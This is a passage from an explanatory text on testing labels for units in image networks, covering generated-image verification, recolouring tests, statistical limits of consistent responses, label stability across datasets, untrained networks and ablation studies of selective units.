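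In the first of two human studies of VITAL, 58 participants rated, among other things, how well pictures of inner units matched photographs that strongly activated those units. VITAL's pictures scored much better than MACO's, but this is partly to be expected, because VITAL is designed to match such photographs.

The second study is more relevant because it followed the occlusion task of Zimmermann and colleagues. It had 42 participants and used nine inner units from ResNet-50. Participants were correct 95% of the time with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with Fourier pictures. The exact percentages are consistent with 126 answers per method, which would mean VITAL beat MACO by only eight answers.

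All three scores are far above the 67% that crowd workers reached with visualisations in the 2021 experiment. The new questions were probably easier, since even the older Fourier method did very well. Görgün and colleagues don't report a condition with photographs or without any references, so we can't tell how much of the 95% was due to the visualisations. They credit the protocol partly to the developers of MACO, which suggests MACO had already been through a similar test. The results are a reason to prefer VITAL to MACO, but they don't show that either is better than a set of top-activating photographs.

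### Drawing the proposed concept

Text-to-image verification avoids the problem of interpreting a strange picture, because the label comes first. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, use it to check labels for units in a network's second-to-last layer:

1. They keep units whose 99th-percentile activation is well above their median activation, and take the 20 images that activate each one most.
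2. They crop these images to the area of strongest activation, sort the crops into groups of similar ones, and use CLIP to choose two labels per group from a list.
3. They give each label to an image generator, which draws a set of new images. The activation rate is the share of these that activate the unit more than 99% of the probe dataset does.

One unit in ResNet-18 had two candidate labels, "curly dense coat" and "small round beards", both based on its top-activating images. The first had an activation rate of 0.98, which Ji and colleagues treat as confirmation. The second had a rate of 0.26, so they consider it doubtful.

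The 0.98 is good evidence for a response claim, because the generated images are new and nobody chose them for activating the unit. The 0.26 isn't evidence that the unit is unresponsive to beards, since only 1% of the probe images exceed the threshold and the generated images of beards did so 26 times as often, though that may be because some of them contained curly hair. Either number would be easier to interpret alongside the rate for images of unrelated labels from the same generator, since generated images in general might activate a unit more or less than photographs do.

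A high activation rate is also weak evidence that the label covers everything the unit responds to. The rate is a form of recall, so a unit that responds to anything red could score close to 1 for "ladybird", and a unit that responds to both red and wire mesh could score close to 1 for either. Ratings of top-activating images measure only precision, so the two measures are useful together, although they still leave out moderate activations.

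Ji and colleagues report a mean activation rate of 86% for ResNet-50, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect's labels. But they calculate this mean after dropping every label that scores below the initial mean. For example, labels that score 0.98, 0.90, 0.50 and 0.26 have a mean of 0.66, but dropping the last two raises it to 0.94. Without this verification step, their mean fell to 73%, so much of the lead over CLIP-Dissect comes from discarding poor labels. Discarding them can be reasonable, but the mean is a strange cut-off for individual labels, because if two labels scored 0.99 and 0.95, the second would fail.

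### Searching for a better label

A label can pass this test even if a better one exists. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to search for better labels. The search starts with ten ImageNet class names, five that score highly for the unit and five chosen at random. In each round, the language model receives the labels with their scores and generates a new one. An image generator then makes five pictures of it with varied camera angles and lighting, and the label's score is the unit's mean activation on these pictures. After ten rounds, the language model generates a summary of the three best labels, and the program scores this summary in the same way.

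For one ResNet-50 unit, the highest-scoring starting labels were "pool table" (0.88), "dumbbell" (0.72) and "barbell" (0.62). In the third round, the language model produced "weightlifting", which scored 1.46. Later labels such as "iron" (0.23) and "weighted axis" (0.16) scored much lower, and the final summary, "table-based exercise", scored 0.66. Across the networks in the study, the language model supplied the winning label for about a quarter of the units, and the starting vocabulary supplied it for the rest.

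Because the score is a mean activation, the search favours labels that describe what activates the unit most strongly. With the three-weight kernel, images of "bright red paint" would score higher than images of "warm colours", although "warm colours" covers more of what activates the kernel.

Two of the evaluations show how much response and coverage can differ. In the first, a generated image of the winning label activated the unit more than a random photograph did 95% of the time, on average. The second compared the unit's activation on every photograph in a dataset with another model's estimate of how well the label fits that photograph. The average correlation was only about 0.05, though this was the highest among the methods tested. Zaigrajew and colleagues take it as a sign that their labels match the full range of activations, which seems too generous for such a low correlation. Rare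 concepts and errors in the estimates would both lower it, so it doesn't prove that the labels are bad, but it is very weak evidence of coverage.

The first evaluation also used the same image generator as the search. When Zaigrajew and colleagues searched with a different generator, the 95% fell to 93% and the correlation barely changed. The labels were therefore only slightly tuned to the generator.

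### Editing the concept out

Generating an image of a concept tests whether its presence is enough to activate the unit. One can also remove the concept from a photograph that activates the unit and see whether the activation drops. Zaigrajew and colleagues did this by instructing an image-editing model to remove the labelled concept. Removing a volcano reduced one unit's activation to nearly zero, and removing a steam train did the same for another.

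Recolouring an object is a more precise test of a red unit than removing it, because removal also takes away the object's shape and texture. An instruction to remove "red" from an image is also ambiguous, since the editor could delete the red objects or give them another colour.

The editor also sometimes left part of the concept in place or changed unrelated parts of the scene. For one unit, the activation rose after one of the six edits. Some edited images differed in resolution from the originals, which alone may have lowered the activation. Zaigrajew and colleagues conclude that people still need to inspect the edits. A helpful control would be to have the same editor remove a different object of similar size. If the activation drops by a similar amount, the original drop was probably not due to the labelled concept.

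### What the search can miss

A unit may respond to a concept that the generator can't draw well. The abstract label "weighted axis", for example, may have scored low because of the images rather than the unit. Specialised subjects can cause the same problem. Ji and colleagues tested a network trained on satellite images, and the generated scenes differed visibly from those images in perspective and texture. The mean activation rate was 75%, compared with 84% for a network trained on ordinary scenes. A low score is therefore hard to interpret unless someone has checked that the generated images show the concept.

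Colour is relatively easy to check because a program can measure how much red each generated image contains. This is useful even when the images look right, since the generator's style and the lighting in the prompt could both shift the colours. Zaigrajew and colleagues found that each of the three generators they compared had its own visual style, and their prompts also varied the lighting, with "cinematic lighting" as one option.

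Generated images also contain things the prompt didn't request, such as the seeds and green leaves of a strawberry, and any of these might activate the unit. To separate the effects of colour and object, one could request a red car, a blue car, a red umbrella and a blue umbrella. Activations of 8, 1, 7 and 1, in that order, would probably mean that the unit responds to colour, while 8, 7, 1 and 1 would point to the car. But the generator might draw red cars as sports cars and blue ones as family cars, so it is safer to generate each object once and then recolour it, or to sweep through the hues as one would with a photograph.

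Responses are hardest to find when no one proposes a label for them. Ji and colleagues take their labels from a fixed list and match them to only 20 images per unit. Their first step also excludes units that are moderately active on most images, which could include broadly tuned colour units. The language model in LINE can propose any phrase, but its proposals depend on the starting labels. For one unit, the search ended at "graduation attire" with a fairly low activation, and Zaigrajew and colleagues think it failed because the starting labels were unrelated to the feature. They also warn that starting with object names can hurt the search for units in early layers, which often respond to colours and textures, although the winning labels for these units still did well in the test with generated images.

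The search can also settle on one meaning of a polysemantic unit. In the weightlifting example, "pool table" had the second-highest score of all, but after trying "flat surface" (0.11), the language model went back to proposing exercise equipment, including "dumbbell" and "barbell" again. Joining the three best labels into one description raised the average correlation across photographs from about 0.05 to 0.07, so the single labels had left something out. Most of the variation remained unexplained, and a longer search along the same lines may not help. It would be better to propose new labels from photographs that span the unit's whole range of activations, including moderate ones.

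## What consistent responses leave undecided

A unit may pass several consistency tests for the label "red": the images that activate it most strongly are nearly all red, its active pixels overlap with red ones, and generated red objects activate it repeatedly. A unit that responds to something else could produce the same results if that thing usually appears with red.

### Red strawberries and blue ones

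Suppose that 95 of the 100 image crops that most strongly activate a unit show red strawberries. The unit might respond to red or to the seeded texture of a strawberry. If nearly all the vivid reds in the probe dataset come from strawberries, we should expect these crops in either case, and another 900 like them wouldn't help us tell which it is.

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one label over another. It is the probability of the result if the first label is right, divided by its probability if the second is right. When a red strawberry activates the unit, both probabilities are about the same, so the ratio is about 1. The ratios for separate images are multiplied together, so if each is exactly 1, even a thousand such images don't favour either label.

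Suppose someone recolours ten of the strawberries blue. A texture unit might still respond to 90% of them, and a red unit to only 10%, perhaps because of some red left in the background. A red unit is then 0.9/0.1 = 9 times as likely as a texture unit to fail to respond to each blue strawberry. If the unit being tested responds to none of the ten, the likelihood ratio in favour of "red" over "strawberry texture" is 9^10, or about 3.5 billion.

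That figure assumes the ten results are independent. If the recolouring program blurred the seeds every time, a texture unit would also fail on all ten. A simple control is to have the program change the strawberries to a slightly different red. If the unit stays active, the program's side effects probably did not cause the failures.

The rest of the dataset also matters. If it contained thousands of fire engines as vivid as the strawberries, a red unit's top crops should include many of them, so 95 strawberries would be evidence against "red".

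Data that agree with a claim are poor evidence for it if the method had practically no chance of finding the claim's flaws. The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo gives this as a minimum requirement in *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026). The top crops meet this requirement for some flaws. If the unit responded mainly to wheels, the crops would have shown wheels, and nobody would have proposed "red". But the crops had almost no chance of revealing a response to strawberry texture.

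Mayo takes her main example from work by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, who compare image networks with people. Both seem equally good at learning categories that depend on how an object's parts are arranged. But when the experimenters keep the parts and swap their arrangement, people change their answers and the network does not. In the training examples, the same parts had always appeared in the same arrangement, just as red and strawberries appear together in the top crops.

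In a reply to Mayo, Bowers describes a case where even correct predictions on new data were misleading. Centaur, a model of human behaviour, predicted withheld data better than existing cognitive models in 159 of 160 experiments. But when his group changed the materials, Centaur could often recall 256 digits, while people can recall about seven. A journal editor answered that nobody should expect Centaur to match people in extreme situations. Similarly, one could defend the label "red" by saying that blue strawberries are rare, which is reasonable if the label only has to predict the unit's response to ordinary photographs, but not if it has to identify what the unit responds to.

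Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Activation to Intervention* that texture and colour often occur in the same places, so the images that activate two features most strongly can be nearly identical even when the features represent different properties. They studied features from sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that re-express a layer's output as a long list of features with only a few active at a time.

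Gu and colleagues tested how much different kinds of evidence help. They gave a language model information about a feature and two similar photographs, and asked which photograph activated the feature more. They used 1,000 features for each combination of four datasets and two image networks. Guessing would be right half the time. With only the top images, average accuracy across these combinations was 67%. Adding images with low activations raised it to 72%. It reached 73% when they also added pictures they had made to show how an image changes as the feature becomes stronger or weaker. These pictures address the ambiguity directly, but on this measure they helped much less than ordinary images with low activations.

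The location of an activation can mislead in the same way. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe a feature that activates on open mouths, but only when the picture also contains eyes and a nose. They studied transformers, which mix information from the whole image. A convolutional unit can only use information from its receptive field, but in deep layers that field may include the leaves around a strawberry as well as the fruit.

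### Objects with a usual colour

A network shown a blue strawberry may still carry information about a strawberry's usual colour, red. Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability*, tested this with 708 kinds of object, each with up to five images and one of ten usual colours. They turned each image grey and then evened out its brightness levels, so that a yellow object would no longer stand out as lighter.

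They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that works from weighted sums of a layer's outputs, to name the object's usual colour. They tested it only on kinds of object missing from its training data, so it couldn't succeed by memorising that bananas are yellow. In the best layer of each of five networks, the probe was right 40–44% of the time. Always answering "white", the most common colour, would score 14%. With the original colours, the probe scored roughly 76–82%.

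Chen and colleagues tested whether some trace of the real colour survived the conversion to grey, using pairs of images that showed the same object in its original colour and in an unusual one. After conversion, a probe could not recover the unusual colour, but probes for the usual colour did about equally well on both versions. The information about the usual colour must therefore come from other aspects of the object's appearance.

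Another probe was trained to identify the objects. About 55–65% of the time in the later layers of four of the networks, the colour probe predicted the usual colour of whichever object the identity probe predicted. This suggests that the colour information is partly tied to the object's identity. The rest may come from broader regularities, since a network could learn that leafy things are usually green without being able to distinguish one plant from another.

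All five networks were transformers, and the probes combined the outputs of whole layers, so the study doesn't show that any single convolutional unit responds to a usual colour. It does show that "objects that are usually red" is a rival worth testing. Four kinds of image are enough to separate it from the others, at least in the ideal case:

| What the unit responds to | Red strawberry | Blue strawberry | Red car | Grey tomato |
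|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Active | Inactive | Active | Inactive |
| Strawberry texture | Active | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| Red and strawberry texture together | Active | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive |
| Objects that are usually red | Active | Active | Inactive | Active |

The red strawberry, which fills the top crops, is the only image that can't help determine what the kernel responds to. Real units will give intermediate activations, so it is better to test many images of each kind, matched for luminance.

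### How far a sample reaches

Even without a rival label, a sample of images can only put an upper limit on how common exceptions are. If a share p of a population of images are exceptions to a label, the chance that 100 random images include none is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is 0.0295. So if we find no exceptions among 100 images, we can be 95% confident that they make up less than about 3% of the population. For larger samples, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of images, or 0.3% for 1,000 images.

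Consistent responses show how often the unit responds only within the population the researcher sampled at random. If a hundred random red patches all activate the unit, this puts a 3% limit on how often red patches fail to activate it. Estimating how often other colours activate it requires a random sample of patches that aren't red. Top-activating images aren't a random sample of either population, so the 3% limit doesn't apply to them.

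The images must also be independent. If the 100 patches come from 20 photographs, and patches from the same photograph always give the same result, there are only 20 independent observations and the limit rises to 14%. The label could also fail on every example of something rare in ordinary photographs, such as blue strawberries, without noticeably changing the overall rate.

Testing many labels also lets some pass by chance. Testing each of a layer's 512 units against 11 colour names takes 5,632 tests. If each test has a 1% chance of wrongly accepting a label, about 56 labels would pass even if no unit responded to any of the colours. If 200 pass, over a quarter could be spurious.

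Repeating the tests on new images would remove nearly all of these spurious labels, because each has only a 1% chance of passing again. Another remedy is to divide the acceptable error rate by the number of tests, which means each test would need a false-positive rate of about 0.0009% to keep the chance of even one spurious label below 5%. Both remedies only address errors that arise by chance, so a unit that responds to strawberries will still pass as a red unit on every new set of images in which the strawberries are red.

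#### A guarantee for the best label

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derive a guarantee that allows for the number of candidate labels. For accuracy, the share of inputs on which the label and the unit agree, every measured score is within

r = √( ln(2C / δ) / (2n) )

of its true value, with probability at least 1 − δ. Here C is the number of candidate labels and n is the number of random inputs. With 1,000 inputs and δ = 0.05, r is 0.043 for a single label, 0.055 for eleven, and 0.073 for the 1,197 labels in Broden. A long list therefore widens the margin surprisingly little.

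The formula is the same for IoU, but n includes only inputs where the kernel is active, the concept is labelled, or both, so a rare colour may leave very few. The guarantee also requires independent inputs. Yan and colleagues think most existing methods meet this condition, but neighbouring pixels in a photograph aren't independent, so the number of photographs is a safer choice for n than the number of pixels.

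The top-scoring label is guaranteed to be within 2r of the best label on the list. It may still be a bad label if the list lacks a better one. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) addresses this with a model that can mark the location of any concept a user names. A researcher can then add "strawberry" to the list, but someone still has to think of it.

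Yan and colleagues also measured how stable labels are. They drew 100 new probe datasets from the original by picking images at random, with repeats allowed, and labelled each unit again on every one. The table shows how often the most frequent label came out on top, averaged over units:

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 (a transformer) | ConvNeXt-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 79% | 91% | 28% |
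| CLIP-Dissect | 67% | 51% | 54% |

A change of label isn't always serious. One ResNet-50 unit got the labels "python", "reptiles" and "sculpture" with different numbers of probe images, and only "sculpture" is a real change of subject. A unit on the border between red and orange could switch labels often even though its response is perfectly regular. Still, 28% is low enough that a single run of Network Dissection on ConvNeXt-Base is hard to trust.

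High stability is limited evidence that a label is right, because every new dataset reuses the original photographs. If all the strawberries in those photographs are red, "red" could win all 100 runs for a unit that responds to strawberries. Yan and colleagues use the 100 runs to build a short set of labels with a guaranteed chance of including the right one, but they assume that the right label beats every other label by a fixed margin. When two labels apply to nearly the same images, the margin is close to zero and the guarantee is very weak. Their formula also treats the runs as independent, which is doubtful when the runs share images.

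### Changing the probe dataset

A different collection of images is a harder test. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar test using collections of text on BERT, a language model from 2018. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated one neuron were about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, they began with dates and described historical events. In novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and bags. Someone who had used only one of these collections would have found a clear and consistent pattern.

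Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen them. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, compared with only 14% of random sets. But they also found patterns in 82% of the sets for random mixtures of neurons. Across four collections, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

According to Bolukbasi and colleagues, the most extreme sentences for almost any BERT neuron or mixture of neurons tend to resemble one another because BERT gives similar sentences similar activations. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of the space of possible activations, so the group at the extreme differs between collections. The same could happen in image networks, which also give similar images similar activations. But Bau and colleagues found that single units in AlexNet matched labels much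 better than random mixtures of units did, so the case against interpreting single neurons in BERT doesn't fully apply to image networks.

The label a unit in an image network gets can change with the dataset. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, ran Network Dissection on 123 units of a scene classifier, once with ADE20k and once with Pascal, which are both parts of the Broden dataset. Sixty units got very different labels. One was labelled "pool table" on ADE20k, with an IoU of 0.07, and "horse" on Pascal, with an IoU of 0.17. Another changed from "washer" to "bicycle". Some other changes were harmless, such as "plant" becoming "potted plant".

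Polysemantic units could explain such changes, but the label from one dataset usually scored below the 0.04 cut-off on the other. Perhaps the unit responds to a shape or texture that has no label in either dataset, and that pool tables have in one dataset and horses have in the other. The datasets also differ in content. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's. The study used only labels for objects and their parts. Colour labels may be more stable, since every large collection of photographs contains plenty of red, but this remains to be tested.

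More recent evidence suggests that labels are less reliable on unfamiliar images. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) had a vision-language model judge whether the labels of an image's most active features fitted the image. The labels fitted unfamiliar images less often, especially in later layers. Some of this drop may be due to the judging model, which could also make more mistakes on unfamiliar images.

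Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset similar to the network's training data. This is sensible for finding out how a unit behaves on the images it normally receives, but it also preserves the training data's correlations, which are the ones most likely to hide a rival label. If the network learned from red strawberries, the probe dataset will contain red strawberries too, and the unit's response to them won't show whether it detects the colour or the fruit. It is better to add a second dataset that breaks up the usual combinations of colour and object.

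### Selective units without any training

The top images of the untrained ResNet-50 already suggested that a unit's preference for a colour isn't a sign of learning. For first-layer kernels, we can work out why. Suppose we draw all of a kernel's weights at random from the same bell curve centred on zero. On a uniform patch of colour, the kernel's output depends only on three sums, one each for its red, green and blue weights. The kernel will prefer some hue unless these three random sums are exactly equal, which practically never happens.

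The preference is usually strong, too. The three sums define a direction in colour space that is equally likely to point anywhere, so it is more than 10° from the line of greys 98.5% of the time and more than 45° from it 71% of the time. With a bias of zero, about one such kernel in eight outputs zero after ReLU for every colour, because all three sums are negative. The others each respond most strongly to some hue, and for some of them that hue is red.

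A kernel like this does respond to red, so a comparison with untrained copies of the network should check whether training produced more colour units or more selective ones, rather than whether the trained network has any.

Selectivity without training also occurs for faces. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) gave AlexNet random weights and showed it greyscale pictures of faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs. They treated each position in a layer's output grids as a separate unit, which gives 43,264 units in the fifth convolutional layer. On average over 100 random networks, about 250 of these units responded significantly more to faces than to the other pictures.

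Baek and colleagues used a significance threshold of 0.001 without correcting for the number of tests, so chance would produce up to about 43 face-selective positions. They found roughly six times as many. These positions also responded more strongly to four new sets of faces, including computer-generated ones, so their selectivity isn't limited to the pictures used to find them. Baek and colleagues also tested the 1,000 ImageNet classes and found selective positions for 39. *Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks* also examines object selectivity in a random AlexNet, with luminance, contrast, size and location controlled.

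These findings show that a highly significant preference for a complicated object, even one that holds up on new images, can exist without any learning. But they concern single positions, and the face-selective ones were spread across many kernels, so they don't show that an untrained kernel detects faces wherever they appear.

After training on ImageNet with extra face images, the network had fewer face-selective positions than before training, but they were more selective on average. After training on ordinary ImageNet, the average selectivity of face-selective positions fell below the untrained level. A researcher who only counted selective positions in the face-trained network might conclude that it had learned nothing about faces, even though its responses distinguished faces from other things better than before.

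### What agreement does establish

Suppose a researcher chooses an activation level in advance, then draws 300 red patches and 300 other patches at random from separate photographs. All the red patches produce activations above the level, and all the others produce activations below it. For each group, the researcher can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of similar patches would fall on the wrong side of the level. This is strong evidence that red goes with higher activation on photographs like these. This correlation would hold whether the unit responds to red itself or to strawberries.

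False alarms can still make up a large share of the strong activations when red is rare, as in the ladybird example. If 2% of all patches are red, a false-alarm rate of 1% means about a third of the strong activations come from other colours.

If a unit is active on red cars but not on blue strawberries, neither "strawberry texture" nor "red strawberry" can be the right label for it. If red raises its activation across many objects, on more than one dataset and at matched luminance, the best explanation is that the unit responds to red. The network might still name every strawberry correctly without that unit, since other units can carry the same information.

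## Testing whether the network uses the response

In the greyscale test by Rafegas and colleagues, VGG-M's error rate rose from 27.5% to 51.1%, so it lost about a third of its correct first guesses. Its top-5 error, which allows five guesses, rose from 10.14% to 26.37%.

The extra errors could come from a few colour units or from small disturbances in hundreds of others. Finding out whether a particular unit matters requires changing the unit instead of the image.

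### Why a response isn't enough

A unit can have no effect on the network's output even if the next layer gives it a large weight. Suppose a red unit's activation r never exceeds 2, and the only later unit that receives it computes ReLU(r − 3). The later unit then outputs zero for every image, so the network's output doesn't depend on r, even if r closely follows the amount of red.

A unit can also affect the output scores without changing the predicted class. If "tomato" leads the other classes by 5 points and the red unit contributes 1 of those points, the network will still predict "tomato" without that unit.

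### Switching the unit off

In an ablation experiment, the researcher fixes a unit's activation at a chosen value, runs the test images through the network again without retraining it, and compares the outputs with the original ones. The choice of value matters. Suppose a network distinguishes tomatoes from limes. Its tomato score is twice the red unit's activation, its lime score is always 1, and it outputs the label with the higher score. The unit's activation is 0.8 for tomatoes and 0 for limes. Half the images show tomatoes, so the mean activation is 0.4.

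| Value given to the red unit | Answer for a tomato | Answer for a lime |
|---|---|---|
| Its own activation | Tomato (1.6 against 1) | Lime (0 against 1) |
| Zero | Lime (0 against 1) | Lime (0 against 1) |
| Its mean activation | Lime (0.8 against 1) | Lime (0.8 against 1) |
| Its activation on the other image | Lime (0 against 1) | Tomato (1.6 against 1) |

Researchers usually ablate a unit by setting its output to zero. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, did this by setting the unit's weights and bias to zero. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, compared replacing units' outputs with zero and with their means in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. Using the means did significantly more damage, possibly because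 a unit may rarely output its mean. For example, a unit that outputs 10 on a tenth of images and zero on the rest has a mean of 1, which it never outputs.

An activation taken from another image is at least a value the unit really produces. For colour, the best source is a recoloured copy of the same image. For example, one can run a red strawberry and a blue copy through the network, then repeat the red run with the unit's activations from the blue one. This removes the unit's response to red but keeps most of its other responses. By contrast, zeroing a unit that responds to both red and wire mesh removes both responses, so accuracy on birdcages might fall just because the response to mesh is gone.

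### What to measure

Overall accuracy, the obvious measure, can hide severe damage to a few classes. Zhou and colleagues describe a unit in AlexNet's fifth layer that responds to beds. The network sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Ablating the unit lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. With equal numbers of test images per class, overall accuracy is the average of the class accuracies, so these two drops together lower it by only about 0.1 points.

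Looking for the class that an ablation damages most can mislead, because with enough classes, some will look damaged by chance. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class. Suppose an ablation changes whether the network is right on four images in every class, and each change is equally likely to help or hurt. All four changes will hurt in about one class out of 16, so about 60 of 1,000 classes would lose 8 points of accuracy. It is safer to predict the damaged classes from the unit's label, or to find them on one set of images and measure the damage on another.

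Even a real drop in accuracy on tomatoes doesn't show that the network uses the unit's response to red, since the unit may also respond to something else about tomatoes. Recoloured images can help, but recolouring itself causes errors, so one needs the accuracy on them both with and without the unit. Suppose ablation lowers accuracy from 80% to 60% on red tomatoes, and from 40% to 38% on blue copies. The drop is 20 points on the red tomatoes and only 2 on the blue ones, which is good evidence that the network uses the unit's response to red. If both drops were 20 points, the network would be using the unit for something other than colour. A small drop on the blue copies would mean little, though, if accuracy on them was close to zero before ablation.

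Class scores are a more sensitive measure than accuracy, because a score can fall a long way before the network's answer changes.

### Which units to compare it with

The effect of ablating a red unit is hard to interpret without comparing it with the effect of ablating other units in the layer. For each class, Zhou and colleagues repeatedly removed the unit whose loss most reduced accuracy on that class, and they used randomly chosen units as one control. Removing five of the selected units lowered the class's accuracy by 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units made a negligible difference. This gap is partly due to the procedure, which searches for the most damaging units.

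The other control was to rotate the layer's axes so that each became a random mixture of units, remove one mixture, and rotate back. Removing single units did more damage to particular classes than removing mixtures did. This is a better control because removing a unit and removing a mixture are equally likely to badly damage a class by luck.

The controls for a red unit should also have weights of a similar size. Zhou and colleagues found that the sum of a unit's absolute weights predicts how much damage removing it does, both overall and to the worst-hit class. Removing a red unit with unusually large weights might therefore do more damage than removing a random unit, for reasons unrelated to colour. A blue unit with weights of a similar size would be a good comparison, since removing it should affect different classes.

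### The dispute over selective units

Morcos and colleagues tested whether units that respond selectively to one class matter more to the network. They used the index

class selectivity = (m₁ − m₂) / (m₁ + m₂)

where m₁ is the unit's mean activation on its preferred class and m₂ is its mean over all the other classes. If these are 3 and 1, the index is 0.5. They then ablated each unit and recorded how much the network's loss, a measure of error that also reflects its confidence, changed on test images.

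In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage done by removing it was 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Nearly all of this negative relationship came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, removing selective units did no more damage than removing others. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units may be misleading.

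Zhou and colleagues found much the same for overall accuracy in AlexNet. Removing a unit from the three layers they plotted never lowered it by as much as 1 point, and removing more selective units did less damage. But removing more selective units did more damage to the worst-hit class. For more than half of the units in the fifth layer, removal lowered the accuracy of some class by over 10 points, and removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points.

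They also trained a simple classifier to predict which of the 365 classes a unit's removal would damage most, using only the unit's overlap with Broden's labels. They fitted it to units from three copies of the network and tested it on units from two others. It was right 38.67% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing. This is strong evidence that the labels are related to what units do in the network, even though most of the predictions were wrong.

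Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, removed groups of units from a VGG-16 trained to recognise the same kinds of place. They tested each class on a balanced task, where half the images belong to the class, so guessing is right 50% of the time. The four units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

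| Units left in the last convolutional layer | Ski resorts (guessing: 50%) | All 365 classes (guessing: 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All except the 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| All except the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The balanced scores understate the damage. Half of the images show places other than ski resorts, and if the network gets almost all of those right, a score of 81.4% means it recognises about 63% of ski resorts, 64.0% means about 28%, and 53.5% means about 7%. Bau and colleagues ranked the units on training images and measured the damage on separate ones, so the result isn't due to picking units that happened to matter for the test images. Across all 365 classes, removing each class's 20 most important units lowered the balanced score to 53.0% on average.

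The units that matched labels best were among the four most important units for many different classes. This is encouraging for red units, because red is useful for recognising many things. But the experiment doesn't confirm that the labels are correct. If the "snow" unit actually responded to large white areas, removing it would still make the network worse at recognising ski resorts.

### Training networks to be less selective

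Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, point out that ablating a unit only tests a network that has learned to work with that unit in place. To find out whether networks need selective units, they trained networks with an added loss term that rewarded or penalised the average class selectivity of all units.

They trained 20 copies of each network at each setting. For ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, a moderate penalty lowered mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. A stronger penalty lowered selectivity to 0.12, and accuracy did not differ significantly from the original. For ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, they could cut selectivity by a factor of about 20 with a 2-point drop in accuracy. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network, to about 25% for ResNet18 at the strongest setting.

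The networks could have avoided the penalty by moving their selectivity from single units to mixtures of units. Leavitt and Morcos checked this by searching for the most selective mixtures, and these also became less selective as the penalty grew. But in the last two convolutional layers, the most selective mixtures were about equally selective at every penalty strength, so the networks may have moved some selectivity into mixtures there.

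These findings conflict less than the titles suggest. Morcos and colleagues measured effects averaged over all classes, while Zhou and colleagues also looked at each class separately, so both can be right. Leavitt and Morcos show that a network can do well with units that are much less selective, but an ordinary network may still rely on the selective units it has. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) also found that some units were important for most classes, some for specific classes, and some for none.

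The studies disagree about whether selective units are worth studying. Zhou and colleagues have the better argument, because a unit that barely affects overall accuracy can still be essential for recognising waterfalls. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2018 study by Amjad and colleagues whose results are harder to reconcile. Removing units one at a time suggested that selectivity doesn't help, but removing many cumulatively suggested that it does.

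Class selectivity is also a poor substitute for colour selectivity. A unit that is equally active on 50 of 1,000 classes and silent on the rest still has an index of 0.91. A red unit that is moderately active on clothes, cars and flowers could score much lower, even if it follows red perfectly. Morcos and colleagues say that their results may not extend to units selective for features. Among the studies Leavitt and Morcos review, the closest evidence is from Ukita, who found in 2018 that removing units selective for edge orientation did more damage than removing less selective ones. Orientation is a simple image property like colour, but a direct test has to ablate colour units, as the 2026 analysis of colour neurons does.

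### When removing a unit changes nothing

A unit may seem unimportant only because another unit does the same job. Suppose a network's output is the larger of two units' activations, a and b, and both are 5 for a red image:

- With both units, the output is max(5, 5) = 5.
- Without a, it is max(0, 5) = 5.
- Without b, it is max(5, 0) = 5.
- Without either, it is max(0, 0) = 0.

If two units together determine the output completely but either can substitute for the other, someone who removes them one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Strictly speaking, the network uses the pair but not either unit alone, because the output doesn't depend on one while the other is present.

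Testing every combination is impractical, since a layer of 512 units has 130,816 pairs and over 22 million groups of three. It is more practical to remove all the units labelled "red" together and compare the damage with that from removing other groups of the same size. One can also keep only the units of interest. In the example, keeping *a* alone gives an output of 5, which shows that *a* is sufficient although it isn't necessary. Bau and colleagues used this method in their test with only 20 units left.

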